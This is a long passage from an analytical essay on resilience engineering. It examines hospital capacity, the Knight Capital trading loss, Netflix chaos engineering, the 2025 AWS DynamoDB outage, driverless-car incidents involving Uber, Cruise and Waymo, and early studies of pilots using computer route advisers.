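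A calculation like this covers only the usual kinds of patients. It leaves out surprises, such as the chemical spill that closes the building, which are the theory's main concern. Recovery time may be a useful supplement. In the queue with one doctor, a small surge took four times as long to clear at 95 percent load as at 80 percent, so a department that takes longer and longer to recover from small surges may be close to its limit, even if nobody knows exactly where that limit is. Ecologists look for a similar slowing in populations at risk of collapse. Unannounced drills can also show whether people can improvise, but they disrupt the work.

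Researchers in intensive care are still looking for suitable measures. *Reimagining the Intensive Care Unit as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) proposes translating ideas from systems thinking into measurable features of a unit's routine work. But any measure that affects budgets or reputations could invite cheating. Stephens and colleagues thought senior managers could watch how capacity was distributed among units, but warned that units might game the system. A ward that already hides beds would have an obvious reason to leave them out of the new measure too.

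### What slack costs

Capacity for manoeuvre costs money, and much of the time it looks like waste. Suppose the doctor at 95 percent load gets an assistant who takes over the paperwork, so that the doctor can treat patients about 19 percent faster. With the same number of patients, the load falls to 80 percent, and patients' mean time in the department falls from five hours to just over one. But the doctor is now idle for a fifth of the day instead of a twentieth, and an accountant who looks only at idle time will want to get rid of the assistant.

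In slides that the FAA (2022) published, Woods listed and rejected three excuses that organisations give for not investing in the ability to handle surprises: serious breakdowns are rare, their record of prevention is improving, and people respond badly because they fail to follow the rules. The first is weaker than it sounds, because events that are each rare can be common when taken together. If a hospital faces 50 independent dangers and each has a 2 percent chance of happening in a given year, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one will happen. An improving record is mostly evidence about familiar dangers, and rules written for those dangers may not fit a new one. However, neither these objections nor the theory can be used to work out how much a hospital should spend.

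Defenders can also say that slack does not have to be idle. The bed-and-chair arrangement uses the same rooms and nurses on quiet days and busy ones. Intensive care units plan which patients they could move to a less intensive ward, which costs far less than keeping beds empty. But somebody has to make the plan, keep it up to date, and get the other ward to agree.

On paper, an organisation's cheapest source of spare capacity is its staff's willingness to work harder. *From Threatening Chaos to Temporary Order through a Complex Process of Adaptation*, a study of intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that resilient performance relied greatly on individual workers' capacity to adapt. It describes this as a fragile safety strategy, because such efforts can hide an organisation's weaknesses and managers may mistake them for a strength of the system. Budgets also don't show that tired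 nurses can do less in the next surge.

Slack that a hospital has paid for may not last. Rasmussen had warned that people adapt to a wider safety margin and use it up. If managers respond to the shorter queue by sending more patients, the load can return to 95 percent once about 4.5 patients arrive an hour. The department will then treat nearly a fifth more people than before, but each will spend more than four hours there, and the backlog from a minibus crash will again take more than a day to clear.

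## Software outages and the engineers who repair them, 2012 to 2026

Researchers cannot flood an emergency department with patients to see how it copes, but engineers at an internet company can overload their own servers, often causing only a few page loads to fail. These systems also change constantly, and each change can cause a failure. Engineers at the video-streaming company Netflix changed its live software and settings hundreds of times a day, according to Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*. AI coding agents now make some changes of this kind at other companies, and have caused outages.

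When an internet service breaks, computer logs and staff chat channels record the events almost second by second, and some of this record becomes public. AWS, the Amazon division that rents out computing power, promises to publish a summary of every major outage and keep it available for at least five years. These records made internet services a good place to try out ideas from resilience engineering, although the most expensive of the early failures happened on the stock market.

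### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares uncontrollably for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

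The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the program's features, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to determine when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

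In July 2012 Knight replaced Power Peg with new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would open on August 1. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to the servers over several days and missed one of the eight. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed. The flag would therefore activate the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth, much as one knob on the Strasbourg A320 set either an angle or a speed.

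From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning.

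Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen showed no limits and raised no alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Nothing connected the limit to the program sending the orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second. Bainbridge had recommended automatic responses to failures that develop this fast, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group.

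The engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt at a repair, they undid the latest change, which is often sensible, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The old code was still on those servers, so orders they would have handled correctly began to activate Power Peg there too.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the update could have prevented the loss. It also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to a failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data. Knight had fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders. A double-check in 2012 would likewise have caught only a server missed in the update, whereas a rule that stopped trading when the firm's total exposure grew too large would have limited the loss from almost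 any runaway program, including an unforeseen one.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013). It neither admitted nor denied the findings. Such an order provides good evidence of which controls were missing, but little evidence of what the engineers saw that morning or why removing the new code seemed right to them.

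### What engineers can see

To study that side of failures, David Woods's group at Ohio State University formed a consortium with the online marketplace Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX. The group's members spent weeks at the companies watching engineers work. In March 2017 about 20 people met in New York to compare cases. A winter storm named Stella stranded many of them there, and they named their study after it.

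For SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* (2017), each company's team presented one recent failure it had already analysed and answered questions from the other companies' engineers. The researchers used logs and chat records to reconstruct what people had looked at, suspected and tried. Experts are usually better at solving problems than at describing how they do it, so a record of their actions is more reliable than their own account of their methods.

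In one case, an engineer wanted to set up a single test server. The installation instructions specified the newest version of Apache, a program that delivers web pages, and an automatic updater began installing that version on several hundred other servers, where it failed to start. The updates were staggered, so the site lost servers gradually while the team wondered how many more could fail before the site went down. The team's monitoring tools also depended on Apache and stopped working. The site stayed online because the updater was broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version.

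In another case, a system started extremely slowly, and even simple commands took minutes. The company recorded every command its engineers typed, for audit purposes. The program receiving these records had stalled, so each command waited until the attempt to record it timed out. Typing commands to investigate the problem made it worse. The third failure involved a service for building and testing software. Engineers restarted parts of it several times before they traced the trouble to a message system hosted by another company. The control panel for that message system still showed it as healthy.

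SNAFUcatchers drew a "line of representation" between engineers and the software they run. Engineers see and change the software only through screens and typed commands, and they infer the rest from mental models. These models are incomplete and soon go out of date because colleagues keep changing the system. Each of the three teams was surprised by a connection it had not known about. They coped by revising their models quickly, and no one needed a complete one. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's studies also had gaps in their models, but their aircraft worked the same way from one month to the next.

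The study is small, and the companies chose which failures to present. All three teams contained the problem before it became a full outage, so there were no unsuccessful teams to compare them with. The workshop is better evidence that experts work with partial models than that they succeed because they revise those models quickly.

The participants also proposed the term "dark debt" for weaknesses that nobody can recognise until a failure reveals them, and listed Knight Capital as an example. That seems too generous to Knight, because its engineers had chosen to leave Power Peg on the servers and could have exposed the fault by retesting in 2005. After a failure, it is hard to tell whether anyone could have found the weakness by looking for it.

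### Causing failures on purpose

Netflix tried to find such weaknesses by causing small failures itself. It began with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours to make engineers write software that could survive the loss. Basiri and colleagues turned the practice into a method they called chaos engineering. Engineers choose a measure of normal output, predict that a particular fault will not change it, cause the fault for some users, and compare them with a control group. Netflix's main measure was the number of videos that users successfully started each second.

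Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, illustrated this with the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to watch, though they may have to find their place again. A program makes the service fail for a randomly chosen 1 percent of users and randomly assigns another 1 percent to a control group. Each group gets its own small set of servers, so the experiment can also reveal strain on the machines. If the first group starts fewer videos than the control group, something else depends on the service in a way its owners did not expect.

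The experiments ran only on weekdays between nine and five, and stopped automatically if they seemed to be harming users too much. Together, the experiments running at any one time could affect no more than 5 percent of traffic in any region. Limits like these are now a normal part of the method, according to a review of the field also called *Chaos Engineering* (2024).

One experiment delayed a request between two services by about 900 milliseconds. By default, a Netflix program had ten threads, or workers, for requests of a given type. If a request normally takes 50 milliseconds, ten threads can handle 200 requests a second, but with the delay they can handle fewer than 11. The remaining requests get a default answer because no thread is free. This is a small example of saturation, and the remedy was to give up on slow requests sooner. If each thread waited at most 100 milliseconds, the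 ten could get through 100 requests a second.

Chaos experiments still miss many surprises, because someone has to think of a fault before a program can cause it. Netflix tested what would happen if a certain service returned errors, and the system coped. In a later real incident, that service's servers were all missing from the directory that other programs used to find them, which the experiment had not covered. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), another review, recommends involving everyone who knows the system in making the predictions. That should widen the range of faults people think of, though they will always miss some.

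Faults that affect few users can go unnoticed too. If a fault stops all viewing on a brand of television that 0.5 percent of customers own, total viewing falls by only 0.5 percent, which is easy to mistake for chance. Netflix's automatic experiments also skipped faults that its engineers already expected to hurt customers.

The limit on traffic leaves a less obvious gap in the testing, because a shared database may cope easily when 1 percent of users retry their requests but collapse when everyone does. Netflix partly addressed this by moving all the traffic out of one region in monthly exercises. But a planned exercise during office hours reveals little about how tired engineers would handle an unfamiliar failure at night.

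Basiri and colleagues reported that the automatic experiments found several badly chosen time limits and some services that were more important than their owners thought. These discoveries are useful but do not show how many outages the method prevented. Only a few teams used the platform regularly when they had to design their own experiments. Someone also had to check by hand that each apparent weakness was real.

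### How Amazon lost an address

Late on October 19, 2025, Amazon's DynamoDB database became unreachable in AWS's northern Virginia region. Many other Amazon services depend on it, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the sequence of events in detail. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, added to that account in a conference talk, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

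Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book. Amazon updates the entries automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic, and three identical programs called Enactors apply the plans. Amazon runs three so that updates can continue if one fails. The Enactors use a lock to take turns, and one that finds the lock taken waits and tries again.

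That night one Enactor was unlucky several times in a row and fell far behind. The following table uses invented plan numbers.

| Event | Plan in use afterwards |
|---|---|
| The slow Enactor checks that plan 110 is newer than the current plan, 109, and then gets delayed | 109 |
| A faster Enactor puts plan 145 into effect and starts clearing out very old plans | 145 |
| The slow Enactor finally applies plan 110, relying on its earlier check | 110 |
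| The faster Enactor's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old | None |

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in a particular order. DynamoDB's entry was now empty. The next update should have repaired it, but each update also saved the previous plan in case engineers wanted to go back to it. The software could not handle a missing previous plan, so none of the three Enactors could repair the entry.

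The DynamoDB team alone received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but the engineers took 15 minutes to find it among the others. Operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem. Many of the engineers' repair tools also relied on an Enactor to make changes. Amazon had avoided using DynamoDB to run DynamoDB's own address system, but had not fully prepared for the Enactors to fail. Engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after they vanished.

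### Why restoring the address was not enough

More than 80 percent of the disruption came after that repair. Amazon rents out virtual computers that run on its physical servers. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each server, which it renews by checking the server every few minutes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that the program stored the results of these checks in DynamoDB. During the outage the checks failed and leases gradually expired. Virtual computers already running carried on, but Amazon could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

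When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew so many leases at once that each attempt timed out before it finished, and the manager then queued another. AWS called this "congestive collapse".

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a system can be fully busy and achieve nothing. Suppose the manager can handle 1,000 requests a minute, each request expires after ten minutes, and 25,000 servers request leases at once. The first 10,000 succeed. The other 15,000 requests expire in the queue, and their servers send new ones, which join behind them. If the manager still processes the expired requests, it needs another 15 minutes, by which time the new ones have expired too. Even if no other servers join the queue, the backlog never clears, because servers keep replacing expired requests with new ones.

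Amazon had no procedure for this situation. After trying several other things, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted selected machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. In the example, the equivalent fix would be to clear the queue and admit fewer than 10,000 requests at a time.

The backlog then moved to another program, which had to send network settings to the new virtual computers. It fell behind, so some of them started without a working connection. Automatic health checks removed these machines from service when they failed a check and brought them back when they passed the next one. The switching overloaded the checking system, which began to remove healthy capacity too. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic removal, which stopped the connection errors it had caused. Most services had recovered by 2:20 in the afternoon.

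An ordinary software defect caused the missing address. Nothing had run out of capacity, and checking the plan's age again at the moment of the update would probably have prevented the error. The lease manager was clearly saturated, since its queue kept refilling while it made no progress, and the network program was a milder case. The problem with the health checks involved both saturation and the mistaken assumption that a machine that failed the test must itself be faulty.

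Engineers could recognise an overloaded queue without Woods's theory, and limiting incoming work is a standard remedy. The theory is more helpful in explaining why recovery depended on people. The automatic systems had run out of responses, but the engineers still had some capacity for manoeuvre because they could restart machines, restrict traffic and switch automation off. At 5:38 they finished disabling the automatic address system worldwide, before they knew exactly how the race had happened. Giving up automatic increases in capacity in this way is a good example of what Woods called a sacrifice decision. It was easier than grounding the space shuttle, because Amazon could do without those increases for a few days.

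### Whether safeguards cause outages

Lorin Hochstein, a co-author of both Netflix papers, argued in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) that automation added to improve reliability removes common failures but introduces rarer and potentially much worse ones. In Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), he counted five safeguards that combined to cause the AWS outage: multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, all-or-nothing updates and the saved previous plan.

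The Amazon case fits his argument well, but famous outages are a biased sample, because nobody publishes a summary when one Enactor fails and the other two keep working. With a single Enactor, this race could not have happened, but the failure of one data centre could have stopped all updates. To decide whether the safeguards were worth having, Amazon would need to estimate how many outages they had prevented.

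Better checking of the design might not have helped either. After the outage, engineers built a mathematical model of the address system and had a computer search its possible states, much as Rushby had done with autopilots. They found that the original design was correct and that small changes over the years had introduced the race. A model from the design stage would have missed the race unless someone had kept the model up to date. Amazon's AI assistant, Amazon Q, helped the engineers build the model and find where it differed from the code. It was less reliable at reading the logs, where it flagged an effect of the failure rather than its cause. The engineers still found this useful because it narrowed their search.

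Most of the changes that AWS announced were meant to prevent a repeat: a fix for the race condition, a limit on how much capacity the health checks can remove, and new tests of lease recovery. Hochstein wanted more attention to helping engineers handle the next, different failure. Howard did have some advice on that. His team had labelled its plans with long random codes, which computers handle easily but tired people were slow to compare in the middle of the night. He urged other engineers to consider what a person repairing the system will see, and to be wary of adding another alarm after every incident.

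## Driverless cars and events outside their design, 2018 to 2026

Amazon's engineers had hours to find out why their servers were failing, but a driverless car in traffic may have only a second or two to respond to a problem. Its designers know it will meet situations the software cannot handle, so they give it fallbacks, such as a person in the driver's seat, a cautious manoeuvre, or a remote worker who can answer questions. Between 2018 and 2026, each of these fallbacks failed on public roads, for different reasons.

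### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software was travelling at about 45 mph through Tempe, Arizona. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to be ready to take over.

The sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds earlier, when the car was about 350 feet away. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, obtained the software's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

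| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
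| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. Whenever it changed the type it had assigned to the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. People cross roads like this every day, but the event was still a surprise in Woods's sense, because the designers' model of the road was wrong, even though Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

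The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely. It would not, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

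Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly it could build up. By a rough calculation, braking within both limits from the start of the delay would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. If the brakes had reached the first limit at once, the car would have hit her at less than 20 mph. If the software had recognised her path two or three seconds earlier, it would have made much more difference.

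Volvo's emergency braking might have saved her, but Uber's system switched it off to avoid radar interference and conflicting brake commands. In Volvo's simulations, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

That left the operator, who had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that Uber had done too little to supervise operators or counter complacency. Bainbridge had warned long before that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs their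 intervention, yet Uber made an operator the main safeguard for software it knew was unfinished.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, later ran cars in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the software misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and started to pull over with the woman under the car, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

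General Motors hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why the car had moved. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and had the wrong position for the car. These errors led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor collision, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another. But pulling over is safe only if the software knows what the car has hit, whereas staying put would not have required it to know where the woman was. The software chose to pull over based on the same incorrect assessment of the accident. Amazon's engineers had a similar problem when their repair tools relied on the component that had failed.

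Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. Its staff met regulators the next day and played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but they did not mention that part aloud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors for a review that Cruise released, and found that the evidence did not establish intent to deceive. But officials who missed the dragging in the video would have thought the car had simply stopped.

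One remedy is for a car to stay where it is until a person has looked at the situation. That might have kept the woman in San Francisco from being dragged, but it requires someone to be available to look.

### The power cut of December 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, employs remote assistance workers who can confirm that it is safe for a car to proceed. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars went through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car first asked for confirmation and waited at the intersection for the answer. Waymo had introduced this precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked well in smaller power cuts.

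In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For about five hours they had no notable trouble with dark signals. At around 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of them, the car then drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

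According to the SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waiting for confirmation is reasonable for one car at a dark intersection, but it failed here because hundreds of cars were doing it at once. Some robotaxis also blocked others, and the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that this is hard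 to untangle if the company treats each car as independent.

### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly remote assistance can become saturated. A company has 800 cars. On an ordinary day, each car drives for 99 minutes between requests for help, and a worker takes one minute to answer each request. Each car therefore needs a worker 1 percent of the time, so eight workers are busy on average. If the cars run into difficulties independently, more than 20 will need help at once only about 0.01 percent of the time, so 20 workers seem like more than enough.

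During a power cut, each car drives for only nine minutes before it sends another request. The 20 workers answer 20 requests a minute, so they need 40 minutes to get through all 800 cars. In each 40-minute cycle, a car drives for nine minutes, waits for 30 and spends one getting an answer, so about 600 cars are standing still at any moment. Doubling the staff would cut the wait to ten minutes but leave half the fleet waiting. Avoiding a queue would take more than 80 workers, over ten times the ordinary demand.

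Growing the fleet can make this worse. With 8,000 cars, average demand rises to 80 workers, but independent difficulties tend to even out in a large fleet, so about 116 workers would keep the ordinary risk of a shortage the same. The company would then have 1.45 workers per 100 cars instead of 2.5. In a power cut that affected every car, the wait would rise from 30 minutes to about 59, even though on paper the company had become more efficient with no loss of safety.

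Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and a company director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that cars told about an outage would not need to contact remote assistance about dark lights. Staff also get an internal alert when these requests suddenly increase. In the example, no realistic increase in staff could remove the queue, but bringing requests back to their ordinary level would. The drawback is that nobody checks the car's judgement at the intersection.

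These changes address another power cut, but the next emergency may be different. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks, and warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be a danger in an earthquake, flood or fire. A car with no connection cannot receive a message about its region. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it had for each car, so outsiders cannot estimate how large a surge it could handle.

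### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's main problem in 2026 was with freeway lanes that road crews had closed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

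Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars to update their software. It began returning to freeways on June 25. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. Around the same time, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

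California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. A spokesman called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrections (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. As of November 30, Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways. California's restriction will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem. The other recall concerned police officers and others directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car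 obeyed an officer who was then briefly blocked from view. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on November 6.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. It had restricted its freeway service twice in the spring before anyone was hurt, which is the kind of sacrifice decision Woods wanted from NASA. However, it lifted the restrictions each time before it had solved the problem.

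The incidents also came in clusters. Seven cars with the same software may well make the same unusual mistake in one area on one day, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do. But shared software also meant that Waymo could update every affected car within two weeks, far faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. This helps only if the update works. After a recall in December 2025 over cars that passed stopped school buses, federal regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after the update.

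Cones, hand signals, school buses and dark traffic lights are all cases where people or events temporarily change the rules for a piece of road. Waymo has mostly dealt with these changes one kind at a time, which is how Safety-I is supposed to work. Each update may well help, but it is hard to cover every kind of change this way.

### Waymo's crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo has a very good record on injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's September analysis, which covers 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 percent. These figures imply about 1,026 crashes for the human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

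Waymo counts its cars' crashes, whoever was at fault. It then uses police records and traffic data to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, adjusting for where its cars drive. Chance is not a serious problem with numbers this large. A count of 185 might easily have been about 27 higher or lower by chance, which would put the reduction between 79 and 85 percent.

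The crash rate for human drivers is less certain. Many minor crashes never reach the police, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing. Waymo also decides where and in what conditions its cars operate, and no adjustment can account for every difference from ordinary human driving. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would crash less often than that average. Even so, the human estimate would have to be more than five times too high to erase the gap between Waymo and the average human driver.

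Independent evidence also favors Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Neither comparison provides much evidence about deaths. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so only about three would be expected in 271 million miles.

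### Whether a good average answers the charge of brittleness

Waymo's defenders can argue that the average includes many surprises. Over 271 million miles, the cars must have met falling cargo, wrong-way drivers and other events nobody had listed, and they still had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have. Human drivers are also brittle, and many can fail at once, for example in fog or on icy roads. Delaying driverless cars until they can handle every emergency would mean accepting hundreds of injury crashes that they could have prevented.

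The arithmetic supports this argument even if a disaster is likely. Suppose a fleet prevents 200 injury crashes a year in a city that has a major earthquake every 50 years. Stalled cars would have to cause about 10,000 more injuries in the earthquake to cancel the benefit, assuming the injuries were equally severe.

Critics can reply that the average covers the wrong kind of event. The 271 million miles are an enormous sample for ordinary crashes, but the sample for citywide emergencies is the number of emergencies. The 829 cars in San Francisco all faced the same emergency, so they were closer to one test than to 829. Waymo did badly in that test, but hardly any of the harm would appear in its crash statistics, which don't count delays such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. The statistics also omit the closed-lane incidents, because luck or alert road crews prevented any collisions.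 NASA similarly counted shuttle flights as successes when falling foam had not caused a disaster.

The safety record of a few thousand driverless cars is not enough to establish how safe a fleet of a million would be. The number of crashes prevented should grow roughly in line with the miles driven, while the harm from a mass stoppage could grow much faster. Drivers can get around one stalled car, but a few dozen can close a district, and if most cars in a city ran the same software, a stoppage might leave no clear route for an ambulance.

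The average strongly supports keeping the cars on city streets, where most of the evidence comes from. It gives much less reason to leave the fallbacks as they are, because a company can have few crashes and also prepare for a city-wide emergency. Regulators could examine that preparation directly by requiring a company to disclose how many remote workers it has on duty, rehearse a sudden tenfold rise in requests, and show that its cars can clear the road after losing their connection.

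## Testing people and AI advisers together, 1987 to 2026

A driverless car makes most decisions itself and occasionally requests help from a person, but in hospitals and airline offices, a computer usually gives advice and a person decides whether to follow it. The person is supposed to catch the computer's mistakes. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how well this arrangement works.

David Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) described a typical computer adviser of the time. The program asked the user for data, then produced an answer that the user could only accept or reject. Woods worried that users who were responsible for the outcome would either reject every answer or never dare to overrule the program. Recognising a bad answer also takes expertise, which users might lose if the program did most of the thinking. He warned that the pair could do worse than the program alone,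 and wanted designers to aim for a pair that did better than either could alone.

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used an expert system, a program meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning. Other researchers later tested computer advice on airline pilots.

### Pilots and a bad route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute an aircraft in mid-flight with the help of a program. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. In the first, pilots drew routes on a weather map, and the program calculated fuel and arrival times. In the second, they could also ask for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The third also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with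 the original one.

One task was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio past widespread thunderstorms. The program treated forecasts as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow together. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received this suggestion chose the route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions. Only one of the ten who had to draw their own routes chose it.

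*An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, a NASA report on the experiment, describes this as a fourfold increase, but the groups were very small. If the version made no difference, a gap of four to one or larger would still occur about 30 percent of the time.

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, so they were not blindly accepting the program's advice. Several looked at a western route, rejected it because of forecast turbulence near its end, and went back to the program's route without considering how uncertain that forecast was. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

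Another task suggests why drawing a route helped. Pilots who drew their own had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on a point where the shortest path passed close to a storm. Seeing this made them consider that the forecast might be wrong. Most pilots who received a finished route looked at it on the national map and thought it was fine.

The suggestions also had benefits. In a task where the program's advice was good, 19 of the 20 pilots with suggestions took the better northern route. Four of the ten pilots without suggestions chose a southern route into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 percent more fuel.

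Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, combined the pilot study with tests of 27 airline dispatchers. They concluded that a suggestion shown early can influence how people assess the situation as well as which solution they choose. The advice may therefore already have shaped how the person checking it sees the problem. One possible remedy is to show the advice only after the person has formed an opinion, though this takes longer.

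### Nurses and misleading predictions

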